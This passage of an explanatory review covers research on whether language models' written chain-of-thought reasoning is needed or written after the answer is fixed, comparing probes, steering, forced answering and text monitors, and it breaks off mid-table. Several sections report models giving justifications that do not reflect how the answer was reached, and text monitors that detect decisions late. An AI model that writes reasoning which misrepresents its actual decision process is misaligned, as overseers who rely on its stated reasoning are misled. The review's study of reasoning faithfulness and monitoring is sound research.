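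Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation requires intact reasoning, since the model has to choose falsehoods that fit the conclusion. This is plausible for the 47 confabulated responses. The 108 incoherent responses suggest that steering also did considerable damage, and their share grew as the steering got stronger.

### Why a flip does not show that the reasoning was idle

Steering shows that a push in a certain direction can change the answer, but not that the ordinary, much smaller variation in that direction determines the answer without steering. Because w is the gap between the average "yes" state and the average "no" state, a strength of 1 is enough to move from one average to the other. The weakest push in the experiment was twice that gap, and the Messi example used eight times it, added again at every token the model wrote.

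The steered model may also have relied on its reasoning. If steering makes a model write that Messi plays basketball, and the model then correctly infers that he could plausibly shoot a free throw, the answer may depend entirely on the text. Confabulation is therefore equally consistent with the model picking an answer and inventing support for it, and with steering corrupting a fact that the model then reasons from.

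Non-entailment, where the reasoning points to one answer and the model gives the other, looks like better evidence that the answer bypassed the text. But Cox and colleagues kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so the vector may have just made the word "yes" or "no" more likely. They acknowledge this and don't take a position on whether steering changed an answer the model had already committed to. For future work, they propose stopping the steering just before the answer. Another useful test would be to give the steered reasoning to an unsteered model and see which answer it chooses.

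*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) checks for this last-moment effect in a model's choice of which tool to call, such as one that sends a message or one that issues a refund. Steering redirected the call in 56–78% of tool pairs across eight models. The check compares the steering vector at each layer with a direction built from the output weights for the tools' names, which would directly raise a name's score. The paper concludes that the model makes part of the choice before the output layer. The experiments did not test whether a chain of thought contributes to that choice.

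### Models trained to reason

The results may not carry over to reasoning models. Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on one such model, GPT-OSS 20B, and found considerably lower AUCs on every task except anachronisms. Steering along the probe's direction changed hardly more answers than steering along random directions. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the chain of thought. On anachronisms, steering failed even though the AUC was above 0.9, so the probe could decode the answer but there was no sign that the model used the probe's direction.

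Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found stronger effects in reasoning models deciding whether to call a tool. A linear probe predicted the decision with high confidence before the model acted, in some cases before it wrote any reasoning tokens. Steering flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and made the models deliberate longer. The written reasoning often justified the new decision. Given this range, early commitment seems to depend heavily on the model and the kind of decision.

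### Forecasts made without thinking

Forecasting is a natural place to look for early commitment because the model can't check its answer as it writes. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, 2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster, a pair of models trained to predict news events from a question and several retrieved articles. For the 32-billion-parameter version, they inserted an empty block of reasoning after the prompt instead of using a probe to recover the answer. This made the model answer at once, and they compared that answer with the one it gave after reasoning normally.

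The answer the model gave immediately, without reasoning, matched the answer it most often reached after reasoning on 67% of test questions, and on 64% and 56% of questions in two sets from a different news source. The model's stated confidence was also nearly the same with and without reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on the test questions. A single pass through the network gave the probabilities of the candidate answers, which almost exactly matched how often the model gave each answer when the experimenters repeatedly forced it to respond.

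Reasoning changed the answer on a third of the questions but raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly sharpens a choice the model has already made.

The matching confidence is weaker evidence that the answer was already fixed than it seems, because they also find that stated confidence tracks how hard a question is. A model can be 40% confident in one answer before reasoning and 40% confident in another afterwards. Reasoning also can't help much with forecasting, because it can't supply missing facts. The smaller, 8-billion-parameter model was right 86–94% of the time when the articles contained the answer and only about 30% of the time otherwise. A mathematical problem, by contrast, contains everything the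 model needs to solve it.

Sarfati and colleagues did train probes on the 8-billion-parameter model, to predict whether a forecast would turn out correct. They wanted to know whether these probes were better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts forecasts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

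ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of forecasts in a bin and N is the total. Suppose a model makes 60 forecasts at 50% confidence, of which 40% are right, and 40 forecasts at 90% confidence, of which 70% are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.14.

The probe's calibration error was 0.044, against 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. When the model claimed 93% confidence, it was right only 70% of the time. But the two were equally good at ranking correct forecasts above incorrect ones, with an AUC of about 0.76 each. The probe's advantage was therefore only in calibration, and a simple correction to the stated numbers might achieve much the same. In a separate experiment on mathematics, one model's stated confidence had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe after such a correction. The probe with the 0.044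 error used hidden states from late in the reasoning. Only the ranking result holds before the reasoning starts, when probes at the end of the prompt already reached an AUC of about 0.76.

Another experiment with this model tested whether the written reasoning reflects the evidence behind a forecast. Sarfati and colleagues removed one article at a time and compared the new forecast and reasoning with the originals. The stated probability moved by more than five percentage points in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs on the same prompt. The probe's estimate still moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of these 107.

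The researchers call the probe a "lie detector", which overstates the result. They measure how much the reasoning changed by combining word overlap with similarity between character sequences, which could miss a single altered sentence that mattered. Each forecast was an average of only three runs, so some of the five-point shifts may be due to chance. When they inserted a fabricated article instead, the model adopted its claims and cited it on 81.2% of 489 questions, and adopted them without citing it on only 2.5%.

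### The car wash question

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, studied a single question, in which someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving in 10. Depending on the system prompt, 85–100% of sampled runs gave the wrong answer, even with thinking mode on. An apparent improvement from thinking disappeared when Jo raised a length limit that had cut off many of those runs before they reached an answer.

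Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. When asked whether Qwen3-8B was going to say walk or drive, the oracle answered "walk" for 15 of 22 runs (68%) at the position just before the recommendation, compared with 17% of the time on unrelated prompts. Jo takes this as preliminary evidence that the commitment is readable before the model writes it.

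The position matters because, in thinking mode, the model has already written all of its reasoning by the start of the response. At that point, the oracle answered "walk" for 6 of the 16 runs that ended in "walk", and chance could easily produce that difference from 17% in so small a sample. Jo reports that the trend from the start of the response to the recommendation was not statistically significant. The stated limitations also include testing only one model, one question and one layer, and not selecting the runs at random. The oracle was also sensitive to how it was questioned. Even when the hidden states included the recommendation itself, it was right in only 2 of 16 runs when asked an open question about the coming answer, compared with 11 of 16 for the walk-or-drive question.

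For five of the six runs that ended in "drive", the oracle answered "walk" just before the recommendation. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long deliberation occasionally overrides it late. But the oracle answered "walk" at least as often for these runs as for those that ended in "walk", so its answers did not predict what the model would do. It may have picked up how strongly a distance of 100 metres suggests walking. Repeating the test with the car wash 20 kilometres away would help to distinguish this effect from a decision by the model.

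## Can probes tell needed reasoning from reasoning written after the decision?

A probe at the end of the prompt gives one reading, before the model has written anything. Researchers can also probe after each written step and compare the result with what a reader could infer about the answer from the same steps. If the probe predicts the final answer while the model is still comparing options in the text, the later steps may have been unnecessary. The probe alone cannot settle this, because the model may still use what it writes after its answer becomes predictable.

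### Three ways to follow an answer through the text

Boppana and colleagues tracked the answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B, on questions with four options. The easier set was MMLU-Redux, a version of MMLU with its errors marked. The harder set was GPQA-Diamond, a selection of 198 GPQA questions. The researchers took the text up to many different points and predicted the model's final answer from it in three ways:

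- *Attention probe:* a probe pooled the hidden states up to that point. Training used randomly shortened chains of thought, so that the probe would work at any length.
- *Forced answering:* the researchers closed the reasoning block early, began the answer on the model's behalf and read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D. Lanham and colleagues had used a similar test on an older model.
- *Text monitor:* another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the question and the partial text and inferred which option the model would choose. Its instructions told it not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no clear leaning.

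Linear probes did little better than guessing at this task. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, the best one predicted the final answer 31.9% of the time, averaged over all positions in the text, compared with 88.0% for the attention probe and about 28% for guessing. A linear probe reads only one token, which may not encode the answer. The linear probes of Cox and colleagues had an easier task because they always read the same position, the end of the prompt. The training settings also slightly favoured the attention probe, because the researchers had tuned them for attention probes and used them for both kinds.

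Boppana and colleagues tested whether the attention probe was working out the answers itself by training one on random labels, which scored 28.2%. This control is weak because no probe could predict random labels on questions it has never seen.

### How the performativity rate works

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarise the difference in a performativity rate. They divide each chain of thought into bins of 5% of its length, fit a smooth curve to each method's accuracy and average the difference between the slopes:

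rate = |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

Suppose that the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 85% to 95% over the whole text, and the monitor's from 30% to 95%. The probe gains 0.10 and the monitor 0.65, so the rate is 0.55. The measured rates were:

| Model and benchmark | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
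| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues conclude that reasoning is often performative on easy questions and more genuine on hard ones. This describes R1 better than GPT-OSS, whose rate of performative reasoning on hard questions was still about half its rate on easy ones.

A rate near zero means only that the two accuracies grew at the same pace. If the probe went from 60% to 80% and the monitor from 20% to 40%, the rate would be zero even though the probe was 40 points ahead throughout. So R1's rate of 0.012 does not show that its answers were undecided at the start. According to a breakdown in the appendix, the probe, forced answering, or both already matched R1's final answer at that point on about 60% of GPQA-Diamond questions. Two independent random guesses would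 do so on 44%.

The GPQA-Diamond results also depend on how well the probes transfer, because Boppana and colleagues trained them only on MMLU-Redux. The probes' average accuracy there was 68% for R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS, and a weak probe could miss early commitment. But forced answering needs no training and gave similar rates, so poor transfer is probably not the main explanation for the results.

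### What a gap between probe and monitor can mean

The monitor can report only what the text discloses, and it is instructed to be cautious. The probe reads hidden states, which encode the question and much of what the model knows about it. On an easy question, a second capable model could often predict R1's answer before R1 wrote anything, simply by answering correctly itself. The monitor is not allowed to do this. Part of the gap between the probe and the monitor therefore reflects how predictable a correct answer is, and testing a monitor that is allowed to solve the question would show how large that part is.

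Suppose the gap does reflect the model's own confidence, and R1 gives option B 95% at the first line, then writes forty more steps without stating that confidence. Those steps may be empty, meaning R1 would choose B with or without them. They may also be a useful check, which usually changes nothing but occasionally catches an error. The performativity rate is the same in both cases, so researchers have to remove or alter the later steps to tell them apart.

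Boppana and colleagues suggest that models don't disclose their confidence because training rewards correct answers. This encourages relevant, mostly true text, but does little to encourage models to be brief or to state when they have settled on an answer. On this view, a monitor that reads the text detects the model's decision late, but the delay doesn't imply that the model is trying to mislead it.

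The comparison between benchmarks has another weakness. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond is harder and requires several steps of inference, so either difference could explain the result. Using hard recall questions, such as obscure dates, and easy multi-step questions, such as two-step sums, would help separate the effects of difficulty and multi-step inference.

Comparing models of different sizes keeps the questions the same. Boppana and colleagues ran the MMLU-Redux test on four smaller models distilled from R1, meaning they were trained on its outputs. The best probe's average accuracy rose from 55% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 73% for the 32-billion one, compared with 88% for R1. The gap between probe and monitor was smaller in the smaller models, especially in the first half of the text. This fits the idea that a less capable model needs written reasoning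 to reach answers that a larger one can produce without it. The trend is uneven, though. The 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models had similar curves, and probes on most layers of the 14-billion one failed, possibly because of unstable training. The gap also closed faster in R1 than in the smaller models.

### Finding the sentence at which the answer settles

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used forced answering to look for the point after which the text stops mattering. They studied three reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B) on competition mathematics (MATH-500 and AIME 2025), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and GPQA-Diamond. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence, made the model answer and recorded its confidence p, measured on the first token of the answer. The commitment boundary is the sentence that brings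 the largest rise:

i* = argmax (pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁)

Suppose confidence is 0.30 before any reasoning, then 0.33, 0.35, 0.90 and 0.92 after successive sentences. The rises are 0.03, 0.02, 0.55 and 0.02, so the boundary is the third sentence.

Every chain of thought has a largest rise, so finding one does not show that the model decided suddenly. The size of the rise is better evidence. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after only 13–23% of the text for Gemma and after 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the boundary's position depends more on model family than on task difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues found a large difference between easy and hard benchmarks.

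The choice of examples may explain much of this disagreement. Scalena and colleagues excluded every chain of thought where the model was right without any reasoning, or where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This removes questions like those R1 could answer at the first line. The experiment measures how much of its text the model needed in the remaining cases, where it needed at least some.

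They also tested the boundary by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to AIME problems by up to 5 in either direction. When they changed 20% of the numbers, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs if the changes came before the boundary and in 95% if they came after it. When they changed half the numbers, these rates fell to 27% and 72%.

The comparison is not quite even, because when Scalena and colleagues altered the text before the boundary, they also deleted everything after it, including any passage that might have corrected the errors. Altering the later text left the answer unchanged in only 72% of runs. In the rest, it changed an answer that the model would have given without any of that text. Scalena and colleagues call the later text epiphenomenal, meaning that it has little or no influence on the answer. Their results support the weaker claim that the later text is unnecessary,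 but errors in it can still change the answer.

Forced answering after every sentence is expensive, so they trained attention probes to recognise the boundary from hidden states. A probe labels each sentence "no guess", "provisional guess" or "final answer", and it signals commitment after two "final answer" labels in a row. Training used only MATH-500, and the other three benchmarks served as new tasks:

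| Model | Benchmark | Signalled before the boundary | Never signalled | Median delay, as a share of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | MATH-500 | 6% | 0% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | New tasks | 3–20% | 0% | 3–23% |
| Gemma 4 26B | MATH-500 | 16% | 25% | 30% |
| Gemma 4 26B | New tasks | 0% | 1–2% | 25–36% |
| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 2% | 0% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B | New tasks | 0–21% | 0–2% | 5–47% |

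The probes also work on logic puzzles and science questions, so they are probably detecting more than mathematical phrasing. But they do not locate the boundary precisely, signalling at the exact sentence in at most 27% of cases. Scalena and colleagues report detection rates above 90% in most settings. They say these rates count signals at the boundary or within two steps of it, but the delays suggest that they count any signal after the boundary. Gemma's results are also odd, because its probe did worst on the benchmark it was trained on, but in an appendix the best probe for the same model and benchmark signalled early in 5% of cases and missed none.

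Since the training labels came from forced answering, these probes predict what the model would say if someone interrupted it. Scalena and colleagues point out that the interruption is itself an intervention, because it pushes the model to commit to an answer it might otherwise have reconsidered.

### A signal read through the model's own output layer

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to hidden states from earlier layers to show which token they make most likely. They counted a model as committed when the correct answer's token had a probability above 0.3, and the text as having reached the answer once the correct answer appeared anywhere in it. Across nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and seven benchmarks, the two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps.

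This figure does not measure the share of faithful steps, because text that lists the options can contain the correct answer long before the model chooses it. A signal that never reached 0.3 would also count as agreeing with the text at every step before the answer appeared. Some of the variation looks more like a measurement problem than a difference in reasoning. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, agreement was about 90% for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 but 19% for the 14-billion-parameter version.

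Li and colleagues classify 58.0% of about 168,000 mismatches as confabulated steps, the most common kind. They interpret these steps as text that continues after the answer has settled. But their rule counts any mismatched step on which the answer's probability changes by less than 0.02, including steps where the signal has been low all along. About 85% of the confabulated steps came from chains of thought in which the signal had not run at least two steps ahead of the text.

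Li and colleagues also tested 2,088 chains of thought in which confabulated steps were the only prominent mismatch. When they stopped the model at such a step and made it answer, accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher than when they stopped it one or two steps away. The gain was 8.0 points on a logical deduction task and 7.7 on tracking shuffled objects, but there was no gain on MATH-500 or GPQA-Diamond. In another test, replacing the text of a confabulated step with text from a different problem lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, compared with about 2 points for other steps in the same chain. Later text therefore seems less necessary on simple tasks, as Boppana and colleagues also found, although most single steps could be replaced with little loss of accuracy.

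To show that the logit-lens signal affects the answer, Li and colleagues used direction ablation, which changes a hidden state h to

h′ = h − α(h · d)d

Here d is the unit vector in the direction the output layer uses to score the answer's token. A strength α of 1 removes the component of h along d. The researchers also tried strengths of 3, 5 and 10 and reported the one with the largest effect. These higher strengths reverse the component and enlarge it, to four times its original size at α = 5 and nine times at α = 10.

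The largest effect was in a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, on a planning benchmark called ProsQA. In 11 of 20 cases, the answer switched between right and wrong. Some outputs endlessly repeated a fragment of the answer word.

Removing this direction would very probably lower accuracy whether the model settled on its answer in the first step or the last, because it makes the answer's token harder to produce. Li and colleagues do not describe a comparison with random directions or with the direction of a wrong answer, so the experiment does not show that the early signal was a decision. A better test would remove the direction at a strength of 1, only during the early steps, and check whether the final answer changes more than it does when another token's direction is removed in the same way.

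Results on ProsQA give another reason to doubt that an early signal is a decision. The models Li and colleagues tested got almost nothing right on this benchmark without written reasoning, but scored above 94% with it. Yet in one ProsQA example, the correct answer's probability was already above 80% at the first of more than thirty steps. If the model could have used that answer, it should not have needed the written reasoning. Their finding that written reasoning helps most where signal and text agree least also depends on ProsQA, since the correlation changes from −0.42 to +0.09 when that benchmark is excluded.

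### Altering one step at a time

A single boundary may be too simple a picture, because useful and useless steps can alternate. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured the effect of individual steps, mainly in solutions to mathematics problems. They slightly changed the numbers in one step, asked for the answer immediately after it and recorded how much the model's confidence in its original final answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. Their true-thinking score averages the two effects:

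TTS = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

They include the altered context so that the score can detect useful checks. Suppose a step checks an earlier calculation by repeating it. If the earlier steps are intact, altering the check might lower confidence only from 0.98 to 0.97, because the original calculation is still there. If the earlier steps contain errors, confidence might be 0.60 with the correct check and 0.10 with an altered one. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.01 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.255. With only the intact context, the score would be 0.01 and the check would look useless.

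Zhao and colleagues call steps with minimal effect "decorative". On MATH, the score was 0.005 or less for nearly 60% of steps from Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. Influential and decorative steps alternated within the same chain of thought.

Later steps scored higher on average, which seems to contradict the finding by Scalena and colleagues that later text does not affect the answer. Both results can be correct, and the procedures may explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues ask for the answer directly after the step they alter. Near the end of the reasoning, that step may contain the answer itself, so a model that copies the altered number will appear to depend on the step. Scalena and colleagues find that the same step can be left out without affecting the answer.

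Asking for the answer straight away causes a different problem for early steps. Two lines into a long derivation, the model may have almost no confidence in its eventual answer, so altering a number cannot lower that confidence much. A necessary early step can therefore score near zero, and the estimated percentages of decorative steps may be too high.

Zhao and colleagues also deleted steps and asked the model for its answer again. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of Nemotron3-Super-120B's accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. The low-scoring steps were therefore mostly unnecessary once the others had been written. However, the remaining steps may have stated the answer, which the model could then have copied.

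Their work also suggests training probes to detect whether the model is using a step, which would come closer to identifying needed reasoning than predicting the model's answer. In a post on an earlier version of the study, Zhao, Sun and colleagues describe computing a direction by subtracting the average hidden state of decorative steps from that of influential ones. When an altered step had led the model to a wrong answer, they steered that step's hidden states the opposite way, toward "decorative". The model often returned to the correct answer, and did so far more than with random vectors. This is good evidence because a random disturbance will seldom repair a wrong answer, though it can easily spoil a correct one. The direction came from one set of competition problems and also worked on two others.

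### What "wait" and "aha" indicate

Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with phrases such as "wait" or "I see now". Boppana and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash mark inflection points, meaning backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations. They called a chain of thought highly confident if the probe gave the model's final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout, which was true of 215 of R1's 522 chains on MMLU-Redux. These chains had 0.020 inflection points per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. GPT-OSS showed the same pattern, with 0.053 per step in highly confident chains and 0.096 in the others.

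Boppana and colleagues write in their abstract that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts in belief. Their numbers support a weaker claim, that inflection points are about half as common in highly confident chains. On average, a highly confident chain of fifty steps would contain one inflection point, and other chains of that length would contain about two.

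Scalena and colleagues instead compared the text before and after the commitment boundary, the point where the model's answer settles. Sentences began with words such as "wait" and "but" about equally often on both sides. For example, roughly 12% of Qwen3-14B's sentences on each side began with "but".

Zhao and colleagues tested whether models use their self-checks. They altered the numbers that came before a correct self-check, then asked for the answer. Sometimes the model followed the check and recovered, and sometimes it ignored the check and gave a wrong answer. In the post on the earlier version, they report that the true-thinking score was below 0.005 for around 12% of self-checking steps from a Qwen-2.5 model and 21% from a Nemotron model. By this measure, the models use most of their self-checks but not all of them.

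The three studies agree that a phrase like "wait" does not prove the answer is still open, but they disagree about whether it is a useful sign. Boppana and colleagues treat inflection points as mostly genuine signs of uncertainty, while Scalena and colleagues find that such words do not reliably show whether the model is still revising its answer. Both could be right, because the first study compares different questions and the second compares parts of the same chain of thought. A difficult question may produce more hesitation throughout, including after the answer has settled. These two studies also counted different things. Scalena and colleagues searched for words at the start of sentences, while Boppana and colleagues instructed Gemini to mark only real changes of course.

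Boppana and colleagues tested whether inflection points and changes in confidence happen close together. They looked for inflection points in the ten steps after a 20% change in the probe's highest probability. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common after such a change as without one, but there was no such pattern on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, they write in the main text that inflection points tend to come before the changes, but an appendix shows reconsiderations following them on MMLU-Redux. The results also varied with the window and the threshold, and the researchers conclude that there is no consistent relationship.

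A single chain of thought can still show a reversal that affected the answer. In one example, R1 had to work out what a line of code would print in Python 3. It first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90% after R1 had gone through all the options. At step 38, R1 identified the difference between the versions, and the text and the probe's prediction both changed.

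### Stopping once the probe is confident

A system that stopped R1 at 90% confidence would have given the wrong answer to the Python question. Early exit does exactly this kind of stopping to save computation. It also tests on many questions at once whether the rest of the text was needed:

| Study and model | Benchmark | Stopping rule | Text saved | Share of full accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
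| Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 95% confidence | 68% | 97% |
| Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 80% confidence | 50% | 97% |
| Scalena and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b | MATH-500 | One "final answer" label | 39% | 89% |
| Scalena and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b | MATH-500 | Five labels in a row | 26% | 98% |

Boppana and colleagues report different savings in their abstract, up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond "with similar accuracy". These presumably come from other thresholds, since a stricter threshold saves less text and loses fewer correct answers. The 50% saving on GPQA-Diamond also shows that R1 wrote a good deal of unnecessary text on the benchmark where its performativity rate was almost zero. Scalena and colleagues also report different savings, up to 55% in their abstract and up to 35% in their conclusion. The higher figure matches their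 best results for Gemma and Qwen3-14B, and the lower one their best for gpt-oss-20b.

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right with its full reasoning. Keeping 97% of that accuracy means getting 873 right, a net loss of 27. Boppana and colleagues use the probe's prediction as the answer, so some of this loss may come from the probe's errors rather than missing reasoning. But the later text probably did change some answers, as it did in the Python example.

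Training can also shorten a model's written reasoning. Zhao and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 300 solutions from which they had removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps. On MATH it then wrote 488 tokens per problem instead of 732, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. This is a reduction of one third, although they describe it as 66%.

Early exit did worst on the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, where the probe trained on MATH-500 shortened gpt-oss-20b's text by only 6% and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

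## When does a probe detect the format of the task instead of the reasoning?

A probe for the kind of reasoning a model is doing needs a stand-in label, often the benchmark each question came from, whereas a probe that predicts the model's answer does not. But benchmarks also differ in layout, vocabulary and number of options. If such a difference coincides with the label, it is a format confound, and a probe can get a perfect score by detecting the format instead of the reasoning.

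Sahoo and colleagues built an experiment of this kind to show how misleading such experiments can be. They are right to warn about format, but their main control would have given the same result even if the model did reason differently on each benchmark.

### Three benchmarks for three kinds of reasoning

Logicians traditionally distinguish deduction, induction and abduction. In deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. For example, if all metals conduct electricity and copper is a metal, then copper conducts electricity. In induction, we generalise from cases. If every metal tested so far conducts, then metals probably do in general. In abduction, we infer the best explanation. If the lamp and the fridge went off together, the power has probably failed.

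Sahoo and colleagues took 250 questions for each kind and gave them to Qwen3-14B:

| Benchmark | Stands for | Task | Options | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | Deduction | Apply rules and conditions to a passage | 4 | 73.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | Induction | Answer a science question | 4 | 93.6% |
| αNLI | Abduction | Choose the hypothesis that best explains two observations | 2 | 91.2% |

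The labels are rough because a science question may need induction, deduction or only a remembered fact. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that ARC may mix types of reasoning, but they argue that this supports their case, because a probe that detected the reasoning each question requires should have grouped some ARC questions with the deductive ones, and theirs never did. This is a reasonable argument about which cue the probe used. It is weaker evidence about what else the hidden states contain, because a probe trained to name the benchmark will rely on whatever identifies the benchmark most clearly.

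The researchers used the same prompt template for every question, telling the model that it was solving a logical reasoning problem and asking it to think step by step. With thinking mode off, they read the hidden state at the last input token. A probe on that state can pick up how the model represents the question, and perhaps a plan for solving it, but not steps the model has not yet carried out.

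### Perfect accuracy and three distinct clusters

Probe accuracy was near chance in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32 of 40. Low accuracy in the early layers is expected because the template ends with the same words for every question. The last token therefore has the same vector in all 750 prompts before the first layer, and it can receive information about the question only through attention.

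Sahoo and colleagues also ran a permutation test, which compares the probe's accuracy with its accuracy on shuffled labels. With 5,000 shuffles, p was below 0.0002. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a consistent difference in layout would produce a low p-value just as easily as a difference in reasoning.

Cross-validation does not help either, because the held-out questions have the same link between benchmark and label as the training questions. *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates* (Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi, 2014) showed this with simulated gene data from two groups of samples processed in two batches. When no gene truly differed between the groups, cross-validation gave a roughly unbiased estimate of accuracy only if batch and group were completely unrelated.

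Sahoo and colleagues also found that the hidden states at layer 32 formed three separate clusters on the 645 questions the model answered correctly. For every pair of benchmarks, the distance between the cluster centres was greater than the average radius of the two clusters. Fewer than 1.5% of points fell inside a cluster they did not belong to. The clusters' intrinsic dimensions differed, at 20.6 for deduction, 28.5 for induction and 33.6 for abduction.

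These dimensions come from TwoNN, a method that Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, introduced. It uses only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and its second-nearest, r₂. Imagine a ball around a point that just reaches the second neighbour. If points are spread evenly at that scale, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. In d dimensions, the volume of a ball grows with the dth power of its radius, so the probability that the second neighbour is more than x times as far away as the nearest is

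P(r₂ / r₁ > x) = x^(−d)

On a flat sheet, where d = 2, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away in a quarter of cases. In 20 dimensions this happens about once in a million. The two nearest neighbours of a point are therefore almost equally far away when the dimension is high, and the ratio of the distances reveals the dimension. The version that Sahoo and colleagues used is

d = 1 / average of log(r₂ / r₁)

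Suppose three points have ratios of 1.02, 1.05 and 1.08. Their natural logarithms average 0.0485, and 1 / 0.0485 is 20.6, the value reported for deduction.

*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) rates TwoNN among the best methods of its type, but the clusters here are a difficult case. Facco and colleagues tested it up to dimension 20, often on thousands of points, whereas each cluster here has 183 to 234 points. With so few points, random error alone is about 7%, which is too small to explain the gap between 20.6 and 28.5, but the gap between 28.5 and 33.6 is less certain. The estimate can also change with the number of points, so Facco and colleagues recommend repeating it on smaller samples. Even an accurate difference in dimension might not reflect reasoning, since a benchmark with more varied subjects could produce a higher-dimensional cluster.

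### How far format alone can go

Sahoo and colleagues first trained an identical probe to identify the benchmark instead of the type of reasoning, to find out what the original probe had detected. The new probe also scored 100%, but it could not have scored differently, because "deductive" and "from LogiQA" label the same 250 questions, and renaming the classes cannot change the accuracy.

They then trained a classifier that received only the number of options. They report an accuracy of 33.3%, which is no better than guessing, yet they describe the option count as an easily exploitable cue. The figure appears to be wrong. All 250 questions with two options come from αNLI, so the classifier should get every one of them right. The 500 questions with four options are half LogiQA and half ARC, so it should get 250 of those right by always naming the same one:

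(250 + 250) / 750 = 66.7%

The reported figure may cover only the αNLI questions. The correction strengthens the warning about format, because a single number unrelated to reasoning is enough to classify two thirds of the questions.

When Sahoo and colleagues kept only the questions with four options, the probe still separated LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly, so the number of options can't be the whole explanation. They attribute the separation to differences in vocabulary, syntax and subject matter. Those differences would probably be enough for the probe to tell the benchmarks apart, but the benchmarks also represent different types of reasoning, so the comparison doesn't rule out reasoning as a cause.

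The prompt template is better evidence that a probe could succeed using format alone. LogiQA questions come with a passage, but for ARC questions whose context and question overlap, the template shows only the question. So a rule that counts the options and checks for a separate passage would correctly sort many, and perhaps nearly all, of the 750 questions without reasoning about their content. A perfect probe score on these benchmarks is no evidence that the model represents types of reasoning.

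### Subtracting the benchmark from the hidden states

Sahoo and colleagues make a stronger claim, that format explains the entire separation. It rests on residualisation, which removes from each hidden state whatever a regression can predict from chosen variables. Here the variables were the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response. The researchers fitted a ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, to predict each hidden state h from these variables. They subtracted the prediction ĥ and trained new probes on what was left:

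r = h − ĥ

The probe's accuracy at identifying both the type of reasoning and the benchmark fell from 100% to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that no geometry specific to reasoning remains.

A small example shows what the subtraction does. Suppose each hidden state is a single number, with two questions from each of two benchmarks:

| | Deduction (LogiQA) | Abduction (αNLI) |
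|---|---|---|
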